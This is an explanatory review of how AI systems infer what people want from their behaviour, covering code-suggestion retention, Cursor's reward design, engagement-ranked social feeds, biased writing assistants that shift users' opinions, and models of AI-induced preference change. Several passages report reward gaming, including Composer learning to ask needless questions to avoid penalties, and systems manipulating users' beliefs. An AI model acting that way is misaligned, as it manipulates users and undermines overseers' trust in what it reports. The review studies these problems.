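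Writers seem to keep much more of what an AI suggests than programmers do. In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, Davalos and Zhang (2026) reanalysed records of people writing stories and essays with GPT-3, an early language model, and of programmers using AI in short laboratory tasks. Writers kept about 93% of the AI's inserted characters in the final text, slightly more than the share they kept of their own. Programmers kept only 14% of accepted code suggestions intact and discarded 62%.

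One possible reason is that faulty code fails when someone runs it, while nothing forces a writer to reread a weak sentence. But the comparison is rough, because the writers saw short suggestions, and Davalos and Zhang counted surviving characters for prose but surviving passages for code. The writers also typically paused for 2.8 seconds after accepting a suggestion, which may have been long enough to judge a sentence properly.

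Keeping a suggestion is better evidence of a writer's preferences than accepting it, but it has the same weakness. A writer may keep a sentence because it suits her, because she never went back to it, or because it changed her opinion. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), writers with AI help put about 28–30% of the AI's text into their final drafts and revised less than they did without it. When the suggestions imitated their own style, that share rose by about five percentage points. The familiar style may have made the text better for their purposes, or only easier to accept without checking.

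Coding agents make checking even harder because they carry out whole tasks and can change many files at once. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. Developers kept about 59% of the agents' code in the version they saved to the project and deleted 30%. In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code, developers kept 65% of the agent's code.

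An automated scanner also found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded changes, compared with 0.15 when the developer and the agent both contributed and 0.12 when the developer wrote everything. Baumann and colleagues caution that the higher survival rate may reflect either better code or less scrutiny. Developers interrupted or objected after about half of their requests in every type of session, but people can object to a visible failure without having looked for hidden ones.

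The response rule assumes that a user who cannot easily check a large change will lean towards refusing it, but these sessions suggest that some users accept such a change because checking it would take too long. The rule could represent them only with a negative ρ, which Zhu and colleagues exclude. For these users, accepting a large edit, rather than refusing one, may reveal more about the difficulty of checking than about the edit.

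### Acceptance as a target for training

Companies that make coding assistants have found that acceptance is a poor target by itself. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first trained Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, which are the edits at distance 1 in the illustration above. GitHub began to also count accepted characters that stayed in the code. An early version of the new training produced overlong suggestions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for those.

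Another way to raise the acceptance rate is to make fewer suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the coding tool Cursor learns from its users' responses. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a refused one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

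0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The system therefore learns to stay silent unless the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If people used the tool as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. Users got about as many suggestions they wanted with fewer interruptions, and Zhu and colleagues' model leaves out this benefit.

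A threshold like this can also stop the system from learning. Suppose it estimates that nine users in ten resemble the first programmer and one in ten the second. The expected acceptance rate for an edit at distance 3 would be 22%, so the system would not show the edit and would not find out which users could check it easily. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of a suggestion, which might partly offset this.

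De Moor and colleagues studied the effect of filtering code suggestions at JetBrains, which makes programming software. Developers there accept about 31% of the suggestions they see. When the company hid suggestions that a model predicted developers would refuse, the acceptance rate rose by 33–48%, depending on the programming language. The share of all code that came from suggestions fell by 10–14%. With only 62 to 151 users in each group, that fall was not statistically significant, but tests on past data had also suggested a fall. The filter had probably hidden some suggestions that developers would have used.

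De Moor and colleagues cite earlier research that found a strong correlation between the acceptance rate and how productive developers believed they were. They also cite an evaluation of early-2025 tools in which experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% more productive, when it had made them about 20% less so. Tools have improved a great deal since then, but the evaluation shows that developers can misjudge whether an assistant helps them, so acceptance rates, which track their impressions, may be wrong too.

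An assistant rewarded for edits that users keep can learn to avoid risky edits. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a case in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, partly on whether users keep its edits, and in one test such training made edits 2.3% more likely to persist. But at one point Composer learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit, because the reward did not penalise code it had not written. The share of responses containing edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward. Asking a question is often the right response to an ambiguous request, but this reward favoured asking even when the request was clear.

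## Social feeds: what people click and what they want

Each post in a social media feed is a proposal that the user can open, like, share, answer or scroll past. The platform uses these responses, known as *engagement*, to decide what to show next. A programmer who accepts a bad edit often deletes it once the code fails, but someone who watches a video she would rather have skipped has no similar way to undo her choice, and the platform records only that she watched to the end.

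Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. She never runs out of milk. But she can't resist Doritos, so she has always bought just a few small bags at a time. The pantry detects how quickly she finishes them and orders large bags, then more of those, and she ends up eating far more than she wants to. In the example, the manufacturer's only aim is to make a pantry she will like enough to buy again, not to exploit her.

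An *inversion problem* arises when a designer's goal depends on a mental state, such as a preference, that the data do not measure directly. The designer then has to infer the mental state from behaviour, which requires a response model. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues compare this to sonar. A crew can work out the distance to an object from the time an echo takes to return only if they know how fast sound travels through the water, which depends on its temperature, pressure and salinity.

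Someone who loves Doritos and someone who is trying to cut down may both empty every bag, so another year of eating records would not solve the problem. A different kind of data, such as a small survey, could help. The survey might find that 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful a week while 18-year-old athletes mostly don't, and the manufacturer could apply that finding to many pantries. Search engineers have already solved one inversion problem this way. Eye-tracking studies showed that people click on results near the top partly because of their position, so the engineers learned to correct for this effect.

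### Two selves sharing one feed

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe the pantry owner's conflict mathematically. Their user scrolls through a feed one item at a time. Her deliberate self decides whether to open the app, taking into account how the visit is likely to go. If an item appeals to her impulsive self, she moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise, her deliberate self decides whether to leave.

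Let v be the average value of an item to the user's deliberate self while it still wants more, and let W be the value of what she would otherwise do with the time. After each item, her deliberate self still wants another with probability q. Each item makes her impulsive self want another with probability p, which the paper calls *moreishness*.

With no impulsive self, she would see 1/(1 − q) items on average. But once she has had enough, she can't leave until an item fails to hook her, which adds p/(1 − p) items. These extra items are worth nothing to her deliberate self, and each one costs her W. So

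average items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average welfare per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If her welfare would be negative, she doesn't open the app. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items she wants | Items she sees | Her welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| More that interests her | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.75 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
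| Even more tempting | 0.8 | 0.83 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Too tempting | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Making the feed either more interesting or more tempting lengthens the user's visit from five items to eight. More interesting content raises her welfare from 5 to 8, while more tempting content cuts it to 2. A platform that sees only the length of visits can't tell which has happened, even if its sole aim is to make her happy. If it keeps making the feed more tempting, her visits grow longer until her welfare reaches zero, after which she quits.

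Temptation can be good for her, because entertaining items may be both more tempting and more valuable. Suppose the value of an item rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1. Her welfare then climbs from 5 to about 6.5 when p is 0.55, then falls to zero when p is about 0.9, where she sees 14 or 15 items per visit, the most the platform can get.

Longer visits can also be worse for her when she has no impulsive self. If a platform replaces one short tutorial with a long series, she may need to watch more to learn the same thing. With q at 0.9 and v at 1.4, she watches ten items instead of five, and her welfare falls from 5 to 4. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan prove that in their model, if the most engaging feed is worse for her than the best available one, it is either more moreish than the best one or holds her interest for longer with less valuable items.

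### Signals that could tell the cases apart

A platform could ask users after a visit how well they had spent their time. If satisfaction rises with visit length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also moreish. The platform could also ask how long they had meant to stay. In the tempting feed above, the user wanted five items and saw eight, so three were unwanted. But reducing unwanted time to zero would be a poor goal, because someone who never opens the app has no unwanted time.

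The number of users is another clue. If visits get longer while fewer people open the app, the platform may be driving some users away and hooking the rest. You can't see this from in-session data alone, because it covers only the people who opened the app.

Changes to the interface can also help distinguish what users want from what they click. A suggested break gives the deliberate self a chance to regain control, so if many users leave at the break, they had probably already had enough. Autoplay does the opposite, so if turning it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. These conclusions depend on assumptions about how breaks and autoplay affect people. For example, some users might leave at a break because it annoyed them.

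### What Twitter's ranking showed people

The two-selves model shows what could happen, but its figures do not come from a real platform. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested for a gap between engagement and stated preferences on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users who each followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. They compared these with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

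Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order. They rated the emotions in each tweet and how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other political side. The table gives the main differences between the sets in units of standard deviation, which measures how much each outcome varied in the chronological feeds.

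| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| How readers felt about the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Whether readers wanted such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Whether readers wanted such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

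Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, even though it chose political tweets that people said they wanted less. Engagement was still some evidence of what people wanted, because participants slightly preferred the ranking's choices across all tweets. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating 20 tweets in a survey differs from scrolling past them. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) independently found that the ranking favoured emotional and toxic tweets.

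Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person, using the ten tweets that person most wanted to see out of about 20. This feed had less anger and less partisan hostility than the engagement ranking. But almost all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and the feed had fewer tweets from the other side. Ranking by stated preference could therefore strengthen *in-group bias*, the tendency to favour one's own group.

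A 2022 audit of Facebook, which Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues describe, found the opposite pattern for race and religion. Facebook's News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower in the United States, and posts by friends of another religion lower in India. Users told researchers they valued these posts as much as posts by friends of their own race or religion. Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more slowly, did not show the same bias. Milli and colleagues suggest that political bias may be partly deliberate, in which case asking people to reflect would not remove it.

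Breaking ties differently may be a partial remedy. Many tweets tied because participants could answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent". When the researchers broke these ties in favor of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. A platform could also choose from far more than 20 tweets, including civil ones from the other side that this small pool may have lacked.

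### What researchers have tried and found since

One alternative explanation for the audit's result is that the engagement ranking also showed people posts by strangers. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) removed this possibility by studying which posts from followed accounts the ranking promoted. The study used a language model to label the values, such as tradition or caring, in posts that 715 US users of X saw in autumn 2024, and compared these with the values each user professed. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings of values were identical, and −1 that they were opposite.

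The correlation was 0.30 for posts from followed accounts in general, but −0.15 for the values that the ranking promoted. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and the Republicans' correlation was slightly positive in a replication.

How well people's responses to posts reflect their values seems to depend on the kind of response. The posts that users liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. People often reply to a post to object to it, yet code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A response model that treats objections as approval will show people more posts they object to. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because it rests on 961 responses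 from 149 people and Epstein and colleagues did not test the mechanism experimentally.

In a larger experiment in 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned users of X to the engagement-ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). 4,965 people completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on wellbeing. This counts against treating more use as more welfare, but it doesn't show the fall in welfare that the model predicts when a feed only becomes more tempting.

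In the experiment, the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after switching the ranking off. The followed accounts that Milli and colleagues used as a record of deliberate choice may therefore partly reflect earlier recommendations.

Platforms already make some use of stated preferences. According to Milli and colleagues, experts from seven platforms agreed at a workshop that many companies predict users' answers to questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use the predictions to rank posts. They also agreed that this can make users more likely to stay with a platform. But people click on posts far more often than they answer surveys, so engagement still dominates ranking.

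Interviews may yield more information per person. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed based on an interview about what they wanted, and 29% preferred the baseline feed. Among people who specified their feed manually instead, 33% preferred that feed and 28% preferred the baseline, a difference that was not statistically significant.

For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 young adults to build a news feed for an imaginary user. The participants considered their feeds better and more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement. They prioritised accuracy and diversity, but also kept posts that were entertaining or personally relevant. The study can't show how common a gap between stated and revealed preferences is, because Kim and colleagues excluded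 people for whom the two matched.

### The cost of steering a feed by clicking

Users who know that a feed learns from them can click to teach it, which makes their clicks harder to interpret. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) points out that people might "like" more posts under a new algorithm because its recommendations are worse and they are trying to correct it.

In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates when such steering is worth the effort. One of his examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her but keep her listening longer. Her deliberate self decides whether to start a song, and her impulsive self determines how long she listens. The music service is designed to maximise listening time, so it favours the singer unless the woman refuses to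 play the songs.

Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer is worth 8. Refusing the singer costs her 8 now, but gains her 2 on each later recommendation if the service switches to calm music. She needs four later recommendations to break even, so she has to plan over more than five in all. In general, steering pays only if

planning horizon > b / (b − a)

where b is the value of the item she wants and a the value of the tempting one. If the singer were worth 9, the threshold would rise to ten recommendations. The condition applies when other listeners' tastes make the singer the service's default choice and there are too few people like her to change it. A user who doesn't look far enough ahead will play every song by the singer, and the service will keep recommending them.

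A button that signals "not what I want" can reduce this burden, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. Let c be the cost of pressing it and k the time she spends on calm music as a fraction of the time she spends on the singer. For a small enough cost, the threshold becomes

(b − ka + c) / (b − a)

If the singer keeps her listening twice as long (k = 0.5) and pressing the button lowers her utility by 1, the threshold falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5. The button helps because she can tell the service what she wants without giving up every song she is offered. Shirali assumes that she knows how much each item is worth to her and that the service already understands users' strategies. A real service has to learn them, so steering could take longer than the formula implies.

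### Is the deliberate self the true one?

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan treat the deliberate self's preferences as the user's actual preferences, but they do not argue for this assumption, which has a large effect on the results. In the feed that shows her eight items, the three unwanted ones add nothing to her welfare, which is 2. Her clicks can't show how much her enjoyment of each of those three is worth. If it were worth 0.6, her welfare would be 3.8. If it were worth 1.5, her welfare would be 6.5, and the tempting feed would be better for her than the original.

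There are good reasons to give impulsive choices some weight. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge that automatic responses are often useful, and can be better than deliberate ones when people have long practice in a predictable setting. A user who has read the same feed for years may recognise in a second which posts she will enjoy. Her considered answers may be less honest than her quick choices, because people like to seem serious. Kim and colleagues asked participants to design a feed for someone else partly to reduce this bias. The Twitter audit also suggests that a deliberate preference can narrow what a person sees.

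An apparent lapse may also be a choice made for a different purpose. Shirali notes that the woman who wants calm music at work may want the singer when she is relaxing. A service that always played what she wants at work would serve her badly in the evening.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from experiments in which people gave up social media. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan report that these people did not seem less happy, and that some seemed happier. If impulsive scrolling had given them a lot of pleasure they didn't acknowledge, we would expect them to miss it. But these experiments measured the effect of giving up social media entirely, so they can't show how much any particular impulsive choice was worth.

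Bernheim and Rangel's cautious rule gives no answer when a person's choices conflict in this way. The pantry owner had found a more practical answer by buying a few small bags, which let her enjoy some Doritos but limited how many she could eat. A pantry that kept to her usual order would preserve that arrangement without having to determine which self was the real one. A feed could do something similar by letting users choose, before they start scrolling, how long they want to stay and when to be interrupted. If more users added breaks as the platform raised engagement, that would be evidence that the extra use was unwelcome.

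## Writing assistants: suggestions that change what people think

In the two-selves model of a social feed, tempting posts change what a user does but not what she wants. A writing assistant's suggestions can also change what she thinks. Suppose the assistant suggests a sentence in favour of school exams, and a writer with no firm view accepts it and comes to believe it. Her acceptance matches what she thinks now, but it is poor evidence of what she thought before seeing the suggestion.

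Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested whether this happens in two experiments with 2,582 participants. They preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an earlier study of more than 1,500 people in which Jakesch found signs of the effect. In that study, participants who wrote about social media with a biased assistant were twice as likely as those without one to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

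### Two experiments with a biased autocomplete

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the newer experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote without help. Others used a word processor in which GPT-3.5, an older language model, suggested phrases of about 24 words that they could insert by pressing tab. The researchers had instructed the model to favour testing. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing but saw no suggestions.

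Everyone then answered questions about testing and several unrelated topics, to help hide the purpose of the study. On a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), people who had written with the assistant were almost half a point closer to its position than people who had written alone. The average would shift that much if nearly half the group moved one step, for example from "not sure" to a mild yes.

The suggestions also changed opinions more than the list of arguments did, so new information can't fully explain the effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of it comes from people working the biased views into their own text.

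About 30% of the participants with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. People who refuse every sentence that supports testing are probably less keen on testing to begin with, which would tend to hide a shift rather than create one. A system that learns from responses would record the refusals and infer that the writer disagreed, while her opinion was moving towards the suggestions.

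The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued with a claim that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the US Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Participants who used the assistant again moved towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not.

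About three-quarters of the participants who saw the biased suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift in people's views. The researchers had expected the warnings to work because similar ones have helped people resist misinformation.

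The random assignment makes this strong evidence that biased suggestions can change the opinions people report soon afterwards. But nobody knows whether the shift fades by the next day or lasts for weeks or months, or whether someone who uses such a tool every day would move much further than half a point.

The experiments also don't show why opinions changed. Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations. Participants may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had written, inferred their opinions from their own text, or found that the assistant's arguments came to mind more easily. An opinion about the death penalty mixes values with beliefs about facts, so the shift may be only partly a *preference change*, a shift in what a person wants rather than in what they do or know. Because the researchers deliberately biased the assistants, the results don't show how much ordinary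 writing tools influence their users.

### Does choosing alone change what people like?

A writer who accepts a suggestion also makes a choice, and psychologists have long believed that choosing something makes people like it more. If so, even an unbiased assistant would change its users' preferences a little whenever it asked them to decide.

Most of the evidence comes from the *free-choice experiment*, which the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rate items such as posters, choose between two that they rated about equally, then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. The standard explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of having given up something good or accepted something flawed, which people relieve by changing how much they like each item.

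Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that this pattern can appear in people whose preferences never change. It needs only ratings that reflect preferences imperfectly and choices that reflect them at least in part. Suppose a woman rates two posters 7 out of 10, but one is really worth 8 to her and the other 6. She chooses the better one 80% of the time. If her second ratings are right on average, the expected rating of the chosen poster is

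0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6

and the expected rating of the rejected one is 6.4. The gap between them has grown from 0 to 1.2, although she values both posters exactly as she did before. Her choice has only revealed a difference that her first ratings missed.

The same mistake can affect studies of repeated choices. In one experiment, four-year-olds chose between two stickers they seemed to like equally, then between the rejected sticker and a third. They picked the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, and the researchers took the gap between this and 50% as evidence that rejecting the sticker had made it less attractive. But if a child chooses sticker A over sticker B, the third sticker, C, could rank below both, between them or above both. B beats C only in the first case, so a child with fixed preferences would pick B about a third of the time.

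Later work has narrowed the objection but not removed it. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, argue that Chen and Risen's general theorem is incorrect as stated, though part of it can be recovered. *When Flexibility Is Stable* cites a proof that the problem shrinks as choices become more random. In the poster example, the problem disappears if the woman chooses by tossing a coin, because both posters then have an expected second rating of 7.

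Chen and Risen's remedy was to have some participants choose only after both rounds of ratings. Any change between those ratings cannot be an effect of the choice, so researchers can subtract it from the change among people who chose between the two rounds. Izuma and Murayama (2013) report in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* that Chen and Risen found no clear effect of choosing in their first study, and an effect just short of statistical significance in their second, which made the choice feel more important.

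Another solution is to use a choice that reveals nothing about existing preferences. In one experiment, participants believed they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed on a screen for two milliseconds, but the screen had shown only nonsense letters. They later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had picked, but not to those a computer had picked for them.

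Izuma and Murayama combined four well-controlled studies and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of the traditional design. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 controlled studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40, with no sign that unpublished negative results had inflated it. Choosing therefore does seem to change liking, but by less than psychologists once thought.

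The effect may not extend to every kind of choice. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, tested it with lotteries that paid real money. Each participant first chose between a target lottery and another that was plainly worse or plainly better, so the researchers could randomly determine whether the participant would take or reject the target. The participant then chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. Over eight such choices, people who had earlier taken the targets chose them 6.05 times on average, and people who had rejected them chose them 6.02 times. With 586 people in the analysis, even a fairly small effect would probably have shown up.

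One possible reason for the difference is that a lottery has exact odds and prizes, while a holiday known only by its name leaves more room for reinterpretation. The first choice in the lottery experiment was also too easy to cause much dissonance. But *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports another experiment in which participants had to compare the items directly, and it also found no effect. Opinions on public issues are probably closer to holidays than to lotteries in how much room they leave for reinterpretation, though none of these studies tested them.

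It is also uncertain whether the effect lasts. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which people still gave higher ratings to holiday destinations they had chosen three years earlier. Izuma and Murayama doubt this result because the comparison choices came after the three-year gap and the study reported no significant difference from them at that point.

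Chance determined who saw suggestions in the autocomplete experiments, so Chen and Risen's objection doesn't undermine the experiments' main result. The objection would apply if a company compared users who accepted suggestions with users who refused them. Those who accepted might agree more with the assistant afterwards because they had agreed with it more beforehand.

### A model in which the AI can change the person

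The response models in earlier sections treat a person's values as fixed, even where she is still discovering them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. They extend the Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that acts repeatedly and tries to collect as much reward as possible. Their version, the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, has five parts:

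⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of possible situations in the outside world, such as what is on the page so far.
- Θ (capital theta) is the set of states of mind the person could be in, such as favouring or opposing school tests.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI, such as the sentences it could suggest.
- T gives the probability of each next situation and state of mind, given the current ones and the AI's action.
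- R_θ is the person's reward function when she is in state of mind θ.

In an ordinary model, T covers only the outside world and there is a single R. Here the AI's actions can change θ, the person's state of mind, and the same action can have different values in different states of mind. A state of mind includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because methods that learn rewards from behaviour usually can't separate them.

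In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, he values each round in which the AI does nothing at 10 and each round in which it shows him a theory at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he values a round at −100 if the AI does nothing and at 100 if it shows him a theory. Over three rounds, starting from his natural state, the totals are as follows.

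| Who judges | AI never shows theories | AI always shows theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob, for all three rounds | 30 | −300 |
| Conspiracy-minded Bob, for all three rounds | −300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is in each round | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

Natural Bob wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while conspiracy-minded Bob wants it always to show them. No course of action is best by both standards, so the designer has to choose which Bob's standard to use.

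A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over time is close to using the last row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Over H rounds, such a system scores 10H by leaving Bob alone and 100(H − 1) − 100 by converting him. Converting him gives the higher total once the system plans at least three rounds ahead, so a program that searches for the highest total will favour it even if nobody intends this.

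More generally, Carroll and colleagues prove that a system maximising total reward will cause a permanent change of mind if the change leads to a higher average reward in the long run and the system plans far enough ahead. The proof assumes that there are only two states of mind and that outcomes are certain.

Making a system plan fewer steps ahead doesn't reliably help. Clickbait gets more clicks at first but later makes users distrust the recommendations, so a system that plans only one step ahead always shows it. A system that plans further ahead may learn to avoid it.

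### Eight ways to decide whose values count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the AI, using several examples besides Bob. In one, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. If his AI assistant encourages him, he becomes one and hates it. In another, a woman called Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise, but after it does, she is full of energy and glad it did.

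| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each moment | The AI converts Bob if it plans at least three rounds ahead |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | The AI converts Bob even if it plans only one round ahead |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one; it also pushes Derek into poetry |
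| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI still pushes Derek into poetry and shows clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they would have changed | The AI does nothing in most of the examples, and could not help anyone to change for the better |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | The AI shows clickbait, and keeps a conspiracy-minded Bob as he is |
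| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the designer considers correct | The designer has to pick it, and may pick badly; the AI can still push Derek into poetry |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | The AI may act only if all of them find the result at least as good as inaction, so it never nudges Diana |

Rewarding the AI for satisfying one version of a person can give it a reason to create that version, as with Bob, or to satisfy that version at the expense of a later one, as with Derek. Forbidding influence, or giving every version a veto, removes this problem but rules out much of what people want from a tutor or therapist. The veto protects Bob, because even one conspiracy theory would leave his natural self worse off than if the AI did nothing. It gives the same result for Diana, because Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for her.

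Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. No objective that uses only the numbers can do both, since the two cases are mathematically identical. Someone has to supply the judgement that exercise is a better influence than conspiracy theories, or add to the model whatever distinguishes the two cases.

To argue that the AI should convert Bob because he would be happier as a conspiracy theorist, one must compare the satisfaction of two different Bobs and add it up over time. Philosophers dispute whether either step makes sense. The figure of 100 would also have to come from what Bob says or does after he is converted, when he has a motive to exaggerate.

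The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Different versions of the same writer may disagree about school tests but agree that the assistant should correct her spelling, so an assistant using even the most cautious objective could correct it. The two cautious objectives need a definition of doing nothing. A writing assistant can stay silent, but a feed has no obvious way to do nothing because it has to show posts in some order. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI knows every reward function and how its actions would change the person, both of which a real system would have to learn.

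### Asking people which changes they accept

Diana may differ from Bob in that she would welcome the change. A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone might enjoy a film but wish she didn't, and in Ashton and Franklin's paper, one author reports disliking mushrooms but wanting to like them. People also have preferences about how their preferences change, which *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls *preference-change preferences*. A writer might be happy to change her mind about school tests after reading the evidence, but not because her word processor kept finishing her sentences.

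Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender ask for consent before showing an item, by explaining how the item might change the user's preferences and asking whether she minds. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about content in advance. The system could also show users what it has inferred about them. If it has inferred from a few evenings' viewing that someone loves 1970s musicals, she could confirm this or say it was an anomaly to ignore.

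They prefer this to methods that penalise a system for causing any "unnatural" change, because some changes are welcome. One such method defines natural changes as those that would follow from random recommendations, which seems a poor standard for how a person should develop.

The proposal requires a system that can predict how each item will affect each person. The autocomplete experiments measured an average shift after a whole essay; they didn't predict how a single sentence would affect a particular writer. They also suggest that informed users would remain vulnerable, since warnings made no difference. But warning people is different from asking for their consent. If users could turn the assistant off after reading a warning, they could at least avoid further suggestions.

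Meta-preferences can also conflict with what a person wants now. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order a burger. Her first request expressed a meta-preference, but her second may be a lapse or a change of mind. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, which leaves the assistant to judge how strong each one is.

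Carroll and colleagues' model cannot directly represent meta-preferences, though they suggest letting reward functions score the change from one state of mind to another. Suppose natural Bob values becoming a conspiracy theorist at −500. If the real-time objective subtracts 500 for converting him, he is protected as long as the AI plans no more than seven rounds ahead. At eight rounds, converting him scores −100 + 700 − 500 = 100, more than the 80 for leaving him alone. Any fixed penalty stops working once the AI plans far enough ahead. An absolute veto would protect him however far ahead the AI plans, but it would also hold him to his first view if he later had good reason to change it.

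Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could first change a user's meta-preferences, meaning which preferences she wants to have, and then change her preferences with her consent. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, so changing them should be harder, but they don't say how much harder.

### When predictions come true

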